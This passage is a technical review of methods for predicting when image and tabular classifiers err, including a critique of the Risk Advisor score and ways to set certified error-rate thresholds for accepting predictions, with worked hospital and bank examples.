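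If the gatekeeper flags an answer, a second set of boosted trees predicts whether the error is severe, meaning that it confuses two groups of classes, such as cats and dogs or benign and malignant. If they predict a severe error, the system switches to the most probable class in the other group. It keeps all other answers unchanged.

The study's confidence baseline flags every answer whose top probability is below the average. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The recall figures here are calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

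| Task | Gatekeeper precision | Gatekeeper recall | Baseline precision | Baseline recall | Gatekeeper's Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Skin lesions | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Prostate tissue | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates present the gatekeeper's higher precision as an advantage, since the system shouldn't overturn correct answers. But the baseline could also be more precise if it flagged fewer cases, and the study doesn't compare the two at equal numbers of flags. On prostate tissue, the gatekeeper was right for 68.28% of answers, slightly below the 68.43% it would have achieved by never flagging anything.

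The gatekeeper and the severity model both learned from the base classifier's errors on its own training set. A ResNet-50 can fit a few thousand images closely, so both models probably had few errors to learn from, and the probabilities they were trained on were probably sharper than those for new images. That would explain why the gatekeeper flags too little, although the study didn't test training on errors from other images. The pet gatekeeper was also trained on photographs from a curated collection but tested on photographs from the web.

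Held-out errors would have been easy to get because the base classifiers were only 68% to 79% accurate. The 1,512 skin-lesion test images contained 314 errors, so setting aside another 1,500 images would have produced about as many for training.

Compared with the classifier alone, the complete system still reduced severe errors on all three tasks, by 7.7% for pets, 34.1% for skin lesions and 12.6% for prostate tissue. The improvement on skin lesions came entirely from fewer false alarms. Benign lesions classified as malignant fell from 153 to 75, but malignant lesions classified as benign, the more dangerous error, rose from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed malignant samples fell from 136 to 115.

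## Computing a risk score: the Risk Advisor worked through

The Risk Advisor is a second-stage model that gives each case a risk score and splits the uncertainty behind the score into parts. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum designed it to work with any kind of classifier and described it in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021). Their *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning* (2022) is a longer account with the same main results. The final formula is simpler than its derivation suggests, and it has a flaw that affects the riskiest cases.

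### Ten models and their average

Suppose the bank wants a Risk Advisor for its loan-default classifier. It runs the classifier on the classifier's training loans and gives each loan an error label. It then trains ten models to predict that label from the application form.

All ten models use stochastic gradient boosting, in which each new tree learns from a random share of the loans. Lahoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose that share (a quarter, a half or three-quarters), the depth of the trees, and the number of trees per model (100 or 1,000). The ten models have the same data and settings and differ only in the random seed, which determines the loans that each tree learns from.

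For a new application, each model returns an error probability, and the Risk Advisor averages them:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10.

The average is usually steadier than any single model's estimate because the effects of the random draws partly cancel out. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all ten models share, such as one caused by misleading error labels.

The Risk Advisor requires little extra computing. On CIFAR-10, it trained in a few minutes, while the base network took a couple of hours. Once trained, it takes only the new case as input, so its trees have to infer the classifier's answer from that case.

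### Splitting the uncertainty

The Risk Advisor measures uncertainty by entropy. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, the entropy in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The entropy is 0 when q is 0 or 1, because the outcome is then certain, and it peaks at 1 bit when q is 0.5. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same entropy, 0.469 bits, because they leave equal doubt about the outcome.

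The method uses three quantities:

- Total uncertainty is H(p), the entropy of the average probability.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the ten models' own entropies, H(p₁) to H(p₁₀).
- Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty is H(p), the entropy of the models' average probability, minus the average of their individual entropies. It measures how much the ten models disagree, so it is 0 when they all return the same probability and positive otherwise. Three models are enough to show the arithmetic.

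| | Split models | Unanimous models |
|---|---|---|
| Error probabilities | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.646 | 1.000 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.354 | 0 |
| Risk score (p + total uncertainty) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The unanimous models each predict a 50% chance of error, perhaps because the classifier was right on about half of the similar training loans. The split models may have been trained on few similar loans. More data could help the split models but probably wouldn't help the unanimous ones, even though the risk score is 1.5 in both cases.

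This way of dividing entropy is standard. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces its modern form to a 2018 paper on Bayesian neural networks, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still uses it. But Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and its inputs. If the bank's form doesn't ask about employment history, defaults that depend on it look like noise. Once the bank adds the question, a model can learn to predict some of them.

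Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the measures themselves. If the models' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.28 bits. If half the models return 0 and the other half return 1, it is a full bit, even though that split rules out everything in between. Epistemic uncertainty is also low for moderate disagreement, at 0.12 bits for two models that return 0.3 and 0.7, even though they disagree about whether an error is more likely than not.

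The Risk Advisor's entropies also describe uncertainty about the error label, which can differ from uncertainty about the correct class. With two classes, the two uncertainties are equal, because the classifier's answer and the error label together determine the correct class. But if the classes are the ten digits, a second-stage model could assign a probability near 1 to "7" being wrong without indicating which of the other nine digits is right.

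Lahoti and colleagues argue that their ten models inherit the base classifier's uncertainties because they train on the same cases. That is plausible near a class boundary, where the classifier's right and wrong answers mix, but less certain for unusual cases. A decision tree gives every case beyond the edge of its training data the prediction of its outermost branch, so the ten models can agree closely on a case unlike any they trained on.

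### What Fano's inequality contributes

To justify adding an error probability to an entropy, Lahoti and colleagues appeal to Fano's inequality, a classic result in information theory. Let X be the input, Y the true class, Z the error label and K the number of classes. Then

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Z | X) + P(Z = 1) × log₂(K − 1).

The left side is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the input is known. The right side bounds it in two steps. If the classifier reads a handwritten digit as 7, the first step is whether 7 is wrong, and H(Z | X) measures that uncertainty. If 7 is wrong, the uncertainty about which of the other nine digits is right is at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, the uncertainty about the digit is therefore at most 0.469 + 0.1 × 3.17 = 0.79 bits.

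The right side of the inequality contains an entropy and an error probability, both about the classifier's mistakes. A second-stage model can estimate both, so Lahoti and colleagues add the two estimates. They present the inequality as inspiration, which is fair because it doesn't limit how often the classifier can be wrong.

Fano's inequality sets an upper bound on uncertainty about the class, which can be rearranged into a lower bound on the error rate. If all ten digits are equally likely for a smudged image, the uncertainty is 3.32 bits and any classifier must be wrong at least 90% of the time. The inequality never gives an upper bound on the error rate. Suppose the bleeding detector mistakes every scan with one kind of calcification for a bleed. For those scans, the true class and the error are both certain, so both entropies are 0. With two classes, log₂(K − 1) is also 0, so both sides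 of the inequality are 0 even though the error rate is 100%.

The inequality also holds for the true probabilities, whereas the Risk Advisor uses estimates from boosted trees, which may be wrong.

The weights don't match either. The Risk Advisor adds p with a weight of 1, but the weight in Fano's inequality is log₂(K − 1), which equals 1 only when there are three classes. The image datasets in the experiments have ten classes, which would require a weight of 3.17, and the tabular tasks have two, which would require a weight of 0. The inequality therefore provides no reason to include p in two-class tasks. A better reason to include it is that entropy alone would give a 90% chance of error the same score as a 10% chance.

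### A score that depends only on the average

Lahoti and colleagues describe the risk score as the sum of three parts: the error probability p (which they call model uncertainty), epistemic uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty. The papers don't draw out what this sum implies, but it takes one line of algebra. Epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty, so adding the aleatoric part back gives the total, which is H(p):

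risk score = p + epistemic + aleatoric = p + H(p).

The disagreement among the ten models cancels out, so the score depends only on p, and the split and unanimous models both scored 1.5. Wimmer and colleagues note that, in general, total uncertainty measured by entropy depends only on the mean of the predictions.

The score rises with p until p = 2/3 and then falls, because its slope, 1 + log₂((1 − p)/p), changes from positive to negative there.

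| Average error probability, p | Entropy, H(p) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.336 |
| 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.569 |
| 0.23 | 0.778 | 1.008 |
| 0.40 | 0.971 | 1.371 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 0.67 | 0.918 | 1.585 |
| 0.80 | 0.722 | 1.522 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | 1.369 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

A certain failure scores 1, about the same as a case with a 23% chance of error, and a 90% chance of error ranks with a 40% chance. (The highest possible score is 1.585. Lahoti (2021), in *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis with the same method, plots the risk score on a colour scale that runs to 1.6.)

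Suppose 100 scans contain a calcification that the detector nearly always misreads, so their p is 0.97, and another 300 scans have a p of 0.30. The risk scores are 1.16 for the first group and 1.18 for the second. A radiologist with time to recheck 100 scans would find about 97 errors by starting with the highest p, but only about 30 by starting with the highest risk score, because all 100 scans would then come from the second group.

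The risk score ranks cases in the same order as p unless some have a p above 2/3, in which case the entropy term moves the most likely failures down the list. The swapping argument that supports Chow's rule also shows that no ranking can beat ranking by p if p is the true error probability. The published tables compare the risk score with other methods but not with p alone, so they don't show how often the difference matters.

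It probably rarely matters for a good classifier. The best possible two-class classifier never has an error probability above 1/2, because it would then do better to give the other answer. Error probabilities above 2/3 occur where the classifier is systematically wrong, which is where a second-stage model is most useful. Lahoti and colleagues tested a linear classifier on data that no straight line can separate, but for that test they plotted p instead of the risk score.

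### Unequal weights

Lahoti and colleagues mention that a designer could weight the parts differently, for instance by giving more weight to epistemic uncertainty if errors on unfamiliar cases do more harm. They used equal weights in their experiments. With weight a on aleatoric uncertainty and weight e on epistemic uncertainty, the score becomes

p + a × H(p) + (e − a) × epistemic uncertainty.

The models' disagreement affects the score only when the two weights differ. With a = 1 and e = 2, the case where the models split scores 1.85 and the case where they agree still scores 1.5, so the bank would look at the split case first.

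Putting more weight on epistemic uncertainty doesn't fix the ranking of near-certain failures. When p is close to 1, all ten models must predict values close to 1, so they hardly disagree and the extra weight adds little to the score. Putting more weight on p helps, but only partly. With a weight of 3, the score rises until p reaches 0.89, and a certain failure scores the same as an input with a 71% chance of error, instead of one with a 23% chance. At any fixed weight, the score still falls as p approaches 1, because the entropy curve gets steeper without limit.

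It would be simpler to drop the aleatoric part and use p plus a small multiple of epistemic uncertainty. Cases predicted to fail with certainty would then stay near the top, and disagreement would still raise the score. The bank could choose the multiple using labelled cases held out from training. It could also avoid choosing one by ranking on p alone and showing epistemic uncertainty in a separate column.

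Gillis and Trappenberg describe several other measures of disagreement that compare an ensemble's members two at a time. One averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, over all pairs. For the split models it gives 0.85 bits, compared with 0.354 for the entropy difference. Adding it to the aleatoric part wouldn't cancel the disagreement, because it isn't calculated by subtracting that part from the total. However, it can become extremely large when one model returns a probability very close to 0 or 1.

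### Twenty-seven classifiers

Lahoti and colleagues tested the risk score on 27 pairings of a dataset with a classifier. Three pairings used image datasets, each with one neural network. The other 24 paired each of six tabular tasks with logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. The classifiers came from six families, counting the two kinds of image network separately.

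Four of the tabular tasks have a built-in shift, because their test data mix the groups the classifiers trained on with groups they had not seen. The wine-quality classifiers trained on white wine, and the test added red. The heart-disease classifiers trained on patients from Cleveland, and the test added patients from elsewhere. The classifiers for census income trained only on men, and those for passing the bar exam trained only on white students.

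The risk score was compared with each classifier's own confidence. For the neural networks, this was the highest class probability. For the random forests, it was an uncertainty score that Shaker and Hüllermeier proposed in 2020, which differs from the forest's share of votes. The table gives error AUROC for the tabular tasks, averaged over five runs, with the classifier's own confidence before the arrow and the risk score after it.

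| Task | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Bar exam | 0.70 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Wine quality, shifted | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.57 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Heart disease, shifted | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.76 → 0.79 |
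| Census income, shifted | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| Bar exam, shifted | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.85 |

On images, the error AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.90 to 0.92 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. It stayed at 0.98 for handwritten digits. The risk score had a higher error AUROC than the classifier's own confidence in 23 of the 27 pairings, an equal one in three, and a lower one in the random forest for heart disease. It also had a higher error AUROC than Trust Score, the distance-based method, in 26 pairings.

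The gain depended heavily on the classifier, averaging 0.11 for random forests, 0.06 for logistic regression, 0.05 for support vector machines and 0.03 for neural networks. Most of the neural-network average comes from one result, on wine quality, where the network's own confidence was only slightly better than guessing. In the other eight neural-network pairings, the gain was between 0 and 0.04.

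Some of the small gains may be due to chance. The census test set has nearly 15,000 records and thousands of errors, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.01. That is small compared with the forest's gain of 0.12, but about as large as the gains of 0.01 in the shifted version. The heart-disease data cover only several hundred patients, so their margins are much wider. The papers don't report how much the results varied over the five runs.

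The built-in shifts changed the risk score's AUROC by at most 0.01 on the census and bar-exam data. This could mean that the score is robust, but the shifts were also mild, raising the classifiers' error rates by only two to six percentage points.

Gollakota and colleagues found a negligible gain over random forests on tabular data, which doesn't fit the large gains here. The different baseline might explain part of the gap. Lahoti and colleagues don't report how well the forests' ordinary vote shares ranked their errors, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.11 would remain in that comparison.

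### Handing cases to an expert

In a second test, Lahoti and colleagues simulated an expert who is always right. They handed over the cases in order of risk and tracked the share of all answers that were still wrong. They then summarised each curve with the prediction rejection ratio:

ratio = (area under the score's curve − area under the random curve) / (area under the perfect curve − area under the random curve).

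The perfect curve results from handing over every error before any correct answer. A perfect risk score has a ratio of 1, and a random score has a ratio of 0.

In the ten invented cases from the start, the errors are at positions 1, 3 and 5. Three errors remain before any handover, two after the first and second cases, one after the third and fourth, and none after the fifth. Plotting the remaining errors against the number of cases handed over gives a curve with an area of 7.5 under it. Random order gives a straight line from three errors to none over ten cases, with an area of 15. Perfect order removes the errors in the first three steps, with an area of 4.5. The ratio is therefore (7.5 − 15) / (4.5 − 15) = 0.71.

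The risk score raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.74 for the random forest on census income, but the ratio stayed at 0.60 for the neural network on the same task. The ratio was again higher with the risk score in 23 of the 27 pairings, equal in three and lower in one.

The match with the AUROC results is no coincidence. With an expert who is always right, the prediction rejection ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The ten cases have an AUROC of 0.857, and 2 × 0.857 − 1 is 0.71. The published figures follow the same rule to within rounding. The handover test therefore repeats the AUROC results on a different scale and adds no new evidence that the risk score works. (The journal version also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which is a genuinely different measure. It rose in 25 pairings and fell slightly in two, both with small neural networks.)

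Like AUROC, the ratio doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, which can mislead anyone choosing a system. The journal version doesn't list the classifiers' error rates, but they can be inferred from its precision-recall results for a random ranking, where the area equals the error rate. On census income, the random forest was wrong on about 22% of records and logistic regression on about 16%.

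With error rate e and prediction rejection ratio R, the share of wrong answers, averaged over every possible amount of handover, is

(e/2) × (1 − R × (1 − e)).

For the random forest with the Risk Advisor, this comes to 4.7%. For logistic regression with its own confidence (a ratio of 0.59), it is 4.0%. So, on average, a user who replaced the forest with logistic regression would have had fewer wrong answers than one who kept the forest and added the Risk Advisor. The forest with the Risk Advisor also does worse on the bar-exam data, averaging 6.6% compared with 4.2% for the small neural network with its own confidence.

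### Better error prediction or a better classifier

The random forest's 22% error rate is poor. About 24% of the people in the census data have the higher income, so a rule that always predicted the lower one would be wrong about 24% of the time. Boosted trees are usually among the best methods for tabular data, and on this dataset they typically misclassify about 13% of records. The Risk Advisor consists of boosted trees, so its large gains over the forests may show only that boosted trees had learned the task better.

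Neither paper compares the Risk Advisor with the same boosted trees trained on the ordinary labels, in this case repaid or defaulted. To make this comparison, the bank could train those trees and score each new loan as 1 minus the probability that they give to the base classifier's answer. This score uses no error labels, so if it ranks errors as well as the Risk Advisor does, learning from the classifier's mistakes has added nothing, and the bank would do better to use the new trees as its classifier.

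Trust Score learns from ordinary labels, so its results hint at the likely result here. For the random forest on the bar exam, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the forest's own confidence and 0.86 for the Risk Advisor, so most of the gain was available without any error labels. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because on census income Trust Score did worse than the forest's confidence, at 0.71 against 0.75.

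Another weakness is that the Risk Advisor learns from errors on the base classifier's own training data. This should do little harm with logistic regression but more with a forest of deep trees or a 50-layer network. The papers don't report how many training errors each classifier made. The good results for random forests suggest that these forests made many, perhaps because their trees were shallow, which would also help explain their high error rates on new cases.

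In-sample labels are likely to make p too low for new cases, even where they are good enough for ranking. The experiments measure only ranking, so they don't show how large this bias is. Even without this bias, averaging the risk score would not give an error rate, because the score can exceed 1.

The base classifier in the image experiments was also weak. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 30% of test images, whereas a well-trained network of that design misclassifies fewer than 10%. Its own confidence had an error AUROC of 0.78, and the Risk Advisor reached 0.80. Both are well below the 0.915 that Corbière and colleagues got from their CIFAR-10 classifier's own confidence, before they added any second-stage model. It is also unclear how the Risk Advisor reached 0.80, because boosted trees are poor at interpreting raw pixels and the papers don't describe any other input format.

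The method as published needs training data, which limits who can use it. A hospital that bought its detector would have to apply the same formulas to its own labelled scans, and the experiments don't test that version.

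## Setting a threshold for accepting predictions, and what can be guaranteed

To use a risk score, the hospital has to choose a threshold t. It accepts the detector's answer for every scan with r(x) at or below t and sends the rest to a radiologist. A higher threshold saves the radiologists' time but usually means accepting more errors. The hospital can choose the threshold by weighing the harm from errors against the work of rereading scans, or by setting the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted answers.

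### A threshold from costs

Suppose having a radiologist reread a scan costs $20 and an uncaught error costs $400 on average. Accepting a prediction that has probability r of being wrong then has an expected cost of 400r dollars, so accepting is cheaper than referring the scan when r is below 20/400 = 0.05. This is Chow's rule with the threshold set by the two costs. The calculation assumes that the radiologist is always right. If the radiologist would misread 2% of the referred scans, each referral costs an average of $20 + 0.02 × $400 = $28, and the threshold rises to 28/400 = 0.07.

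A missed bleed usually does more harm than a false alarm, so "bleeding" and "no bleeding" answers need different thresholds. If a missed bleed costs $4,000, a false alarm costs $200, and the radiologist is always right, the threshold is 0.005 for "no bleeding" answers and 0.1 for "bleeding" answers.

These thresholds only make sense if the scores are calibrated. A hospital that doubts its scores are calibrated can instead calculate the total loss at several thresholds on labelled cases and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

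Penalties are often hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of assigning a penalty to a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. Its method lets the user set a maximum selective risk instead.

A cost threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of each accepted case, so the average risk of accepted cases is below 0.05. A 5% limit on selective risk applies only to the average, so some accepted cases may be much riskier. In the ten-case table at the start, the six lowest-risk cases have an average score of 0.12, but the riskiest of them scores 0.25.

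### From an observed error rate to an upper bound

To meet a 5% limit, the hospital might pick the highest threshold at which no more than 5% of accepted calibration cases were errors. The error rate on new cases would often exceed 5%. Even when the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 20 accepted cases has a 36% chance of containing no errors. Searching for the highest threshold that meets the limit also favours thresholds that happened to have fewer errors in this sample than they would on new cases.

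The usual remedy is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, from 1934. If m accepted cases contain k errors, the bound U is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have probability δ:

P(Binomial(m, U) ≤ k) = δ.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true error rate were above U, the probability of seeing so few errors would be less than δ. The hospital certifies a threshold when U is at or below its target error rate.

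With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − U)^m = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/m). The hospital then needs 59 accepted cases for a 5% target, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05, and 299 for a 1% target. Dividing 3 by the target gives a good approximation. Each observed error raises the number required. For the 5% target, the hospital needs 93 accepted cases if one is an error and 124 if two are.

The margin of error used in opinion polls is a poor substitute for the exact bound because it relies on a normal approximation. When there are no errors in 20 cases, this method puts the upper limit on the error rate at 0%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. *SIFT* (2026) notes that normal approximations give only asymptotic guarantees, which hold in the limit as the sample size grows.

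### Testing several thresholds

Nobody knows beforehand which threshold will pass, so the hospital will want to try several. The procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze the base classifier and the second-stage model.
2. Write down the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels. Evenly spaced quantiles of the scores on older data will do.
3. Draw a fresh, random calibration set from the cases the rule will meet, and count the accepted cases and errors at each threshold.
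4. Compute each upper bound with δ divided by the number of candidates.
5. Of the thresholds whose bound meets the target, keep the one that accepts the most cases. If none passes, refer everything.

Step 4 is the Bonferroni correction. A bound computed at δ = 0.05 has a probability of up to 0.05 of being too low, so with four bounds the chance that at least one is too low could reach 0.20. Computing each bound at δ = 0.0125 keeps that chance to at most 0.05, however strongly the four results depend on one another.

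Here is an invented example with 500 calibration scans, four thresholds and a 5% target.

| Accepted scans | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 4.3% | passes |
| 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 4.8% | passes |
| 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 5.1% | fails |
| 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 6.8% | fails |

The hospital keeps the second threshold, which accepts 40% of scans. The third probably meets the target too, but 300 accepted cases aren't enough to certify it.

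The number of accepted cases required grows slowly with the number of thresholds tried. With 315 rules, δ for each is 0.05/315, and a 5% target requires 171 accepted cases without an error, compared with 59 for a single rule. A 1% target with the same 315 rules requires 871.

The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the calibration set. If many hospitals followed this procedure, we would expect at most one in 20 to certify a rule whose true error rate is above the target. This guarantee holds however poor the second-stage model is, though a poor score leaves fewer accepted cases. It does require the cases to be independent, and 200 scans from 50 patients contain less information than the binomial calculation assumes.

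### Where the method comes from

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this kind of bound to deep networks. They sort the calibration cases by confidence and find the threshold by binary search, starting in the middle, then loosening the threshold if the bound meets the target and tightening it if not. With 5,000 cases, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound uses δ/13.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.54% accurate, using the confidence baseline as the score and a strict δ of 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the chosen rule accepted 78.6% of test images, and 0.92% of those predictions were wrong. Across six targets from 1% to 6%, the test error never exceeded the bound.

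Their proof sketch has a gap. It treats each threshold in the search as fixed in advance, but after the first step the search chooses thresholds using the calibration labels. Fixing the list of thresholds before using those labels avoids the problem.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the task as hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds the target α, and the p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the error rate were exactly α. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds. For selective risk, this is equivalent to the Clopper–Pearson test.

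The new framing is much more general. It can impose several limits at once, such as one on missed bleeds and another on false alarms, by using the largest of their p-values. It also works when selective risk doesn't fall steadily as the threshold tightens, as in the ten-case table.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the Bonferroni correction. The hospital tests its thresholds in an order set beforehand, usually from strict to loose, uses the full δ of 0.05 for each test, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the invented example, the third threshold's bound falls from 5.1% to 4.3%, so the hospital could accept 60% of scans instead of 40%.

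The procedure has to start at a threshold that accepts enough calibration cases to be able to pass. A threshold that accepts only 40 can't pass a 5% target even with no errors, so the procedure would stop at once.

Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos and others, gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. It limits the expected loss, averaged over both the draw of the calibration set and the new case, so an individual hospital's error rate could exceed the target more often than one time in 20. The standard theorem, described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), requires a loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious, a condition that selective risk doesn't meet.

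Conformal risk control can limit the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, because that share never rises as the threshold tightens. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 2% limit, the hospital takes the loosest threshold at which (errors + 1)/1,001 is at most 0.02, which allows 19 accepted errors. A Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence would allow only 12. But if the rule accepts half of all cases, a 2% limit across all cases can mean that 4% of accepted cases are wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, with a bound that depends on how stable the choice of threshold is.

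### ShiftGuard: five scores under one certificate

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used the Bonferroni procedure to test whether a more elaborate risk score lets a user accept more answers. The base classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which was trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

Gogulapati compared five scores:

- one minus the highest class probability (the confidence baseline)
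- the entropy of the class probabilities
- the distance from the image's internal features to the average for the predicted class
- a logistic regression on highest probability and entropy
- a logistic regression on all three signals.

The two regressions are second-stage models, trained on 1,000 held-out images, 76 of which the classifier got wrong. The class averages came from a separate 1,000 images, and another 1,000 served as the calibration set. Each of the five scores had 21 candidate thresholds, and each threshold was tested on the first 250, the first 500 and all 1,000 calibration images, giving 5 × 21 × 3 = 315 rules.

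The table shows the share of test images accepted at a 5% target.

| Score | Error AUROC | Coverage, 250 images | Coverage, 500 images | Coverage, 1,000 images | Test error among accepted, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Distance | 0.822 | none | none | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| Probability + entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 2.05% |
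| All three | 0.881 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% | 2.21% |

Adding distance made the score worse. The three-signal model's AUROC was 0.042 below that of the two-signal model, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.049. It couldn't certify the 5% target with 250 calibration images, so it would have referred every case. (At a 10% target the scores hardly differed with 1,000 calibration images, apart from distance alone, but the classifier met that target on the test set without rejecting anything.)

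The three-signal model did worse than entropy mostly among the images that the scores rated safest. The safest half of the test set contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the three-signal model. Such errors matter a great deal when the calibration set is small. With 250 calibration images and 315 rules, a threshold has to accept at least 171 images if none is an error, and at least 220 if one is. The entropy threshold accepted 178 images with no errors, which gave a bound of 4.80%.

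Entropy was the better score, but its certificate also depended on luck. On the test set, 0.65% of the answers accepted at that threshold were wrong, so a new sample of 178 accepted answers would contain no errors only about 31% of the time. For the three-signal model at a similar coverage, the chance is about 6%. With a different sample of 250 images, entropy could easily have failed to get a certificate too.

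The bounds look very cautious, since only about 2% of accepted answers were wrong when the target was 5%. Much of this caution comes from correcting for 315 rules, which Gogulapati needed to compare five scores and three sample sizes under one guarantee. A hospital with one score, one calibration set and 21 thresholds would need 118 accepted cases without an error instead of 171.

Gogulapati suggests that distance mostly repeats what confidence already captures, and that its noise reorders the many very confident answers, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The three-signal model's error probabilities were slightly better calibrated than the two-signal model's, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed the problem.

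These results come from one training run of one network on one dataset. The distance measure is also simple, and Trust Score or a measure that accounts for correlated features might have done better. Despite the name, the experiments used only clean images, not shifted data.

### Single cases

A certificate limits the error rate across all accepted scans, which gives little information about any one scan. Selective risk can be below 5% even if the detector is wrong half the time on some small group of accepted scans.

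It would be better to guarantee that each accepted scan has an error probability below 5%, but without assumptions about the data, no method can do this and still accept a useful share of cases. Suppose a hospital sets its rule using 1,000 calibration cases, and the rule accepts a certain kind of scan. Suppose the true labels were then changed in a tiny region of those scans, so that the detector was always wrong there. If one scan in a million falls in that region, there is a 99.9% chance that the calibration set contains none of them, and the hospital would end up with the same rule and still accept those scans. When inputs vary continuously, every input lies inside regions that small, so this could happen around any accepted scan.

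The formal results concern prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), notes that an exact guarantee for each input is usually not achievable. Barber, Candès and colleagues, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), look for a guarantee weaker than that but stronger than an average over all inputs. One option is a guarantee for every group of inputs above a certain size, without specifying the groups. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) summarises their finding that the ordinary method for building prediction sets already achieves this when run at a stricter level.

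A hospital can keep the error rate at or below 5% in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of accepted cases by holding the overall error rate among accepted cases to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in a group containing exactly a tenth of those cases, they would be 5% of it. Certifying the 0.5% rate requires 598 accepted cases with no errors, which few classifiers could manage while still accepting a useful share of cases.

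### Named groups and classes

Guarantees for groups named in advance are more practical. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists them and guarantees for each class among the partial ways around the impossibility results. An overall limit on the error rate can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of accepted scans come from the emergency department, with a 3% error rate, and 10% come from out-patients, with a 23% error rate, the overall error rate is 5%. The hospital can give each department its own threshold and bound, but it then needs enough labelled cases from each.

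*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted calibration cases give an 80% chance of a certificate when the target error rate is 10%, the confidence level is 95% and the true error rate is 5%. One group needs 179 cases. Fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in all. If the true error rate in those 50 groups is 9%, each needs 13,407 cases, because showing that 9% is below 10% takes a great deal of data. A hospital with few labels therefore gains more from a stricter threshold, which lowers the error rate among accepted cases, than from testing fewer groups.

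Merging groups makes certificates easier to get, but the merged group may not be meaningful to the people who rely on it. Priye and colleagues found that allowing merges only within meaningful categories cut certified coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points on a set of requests to conversational assistants.

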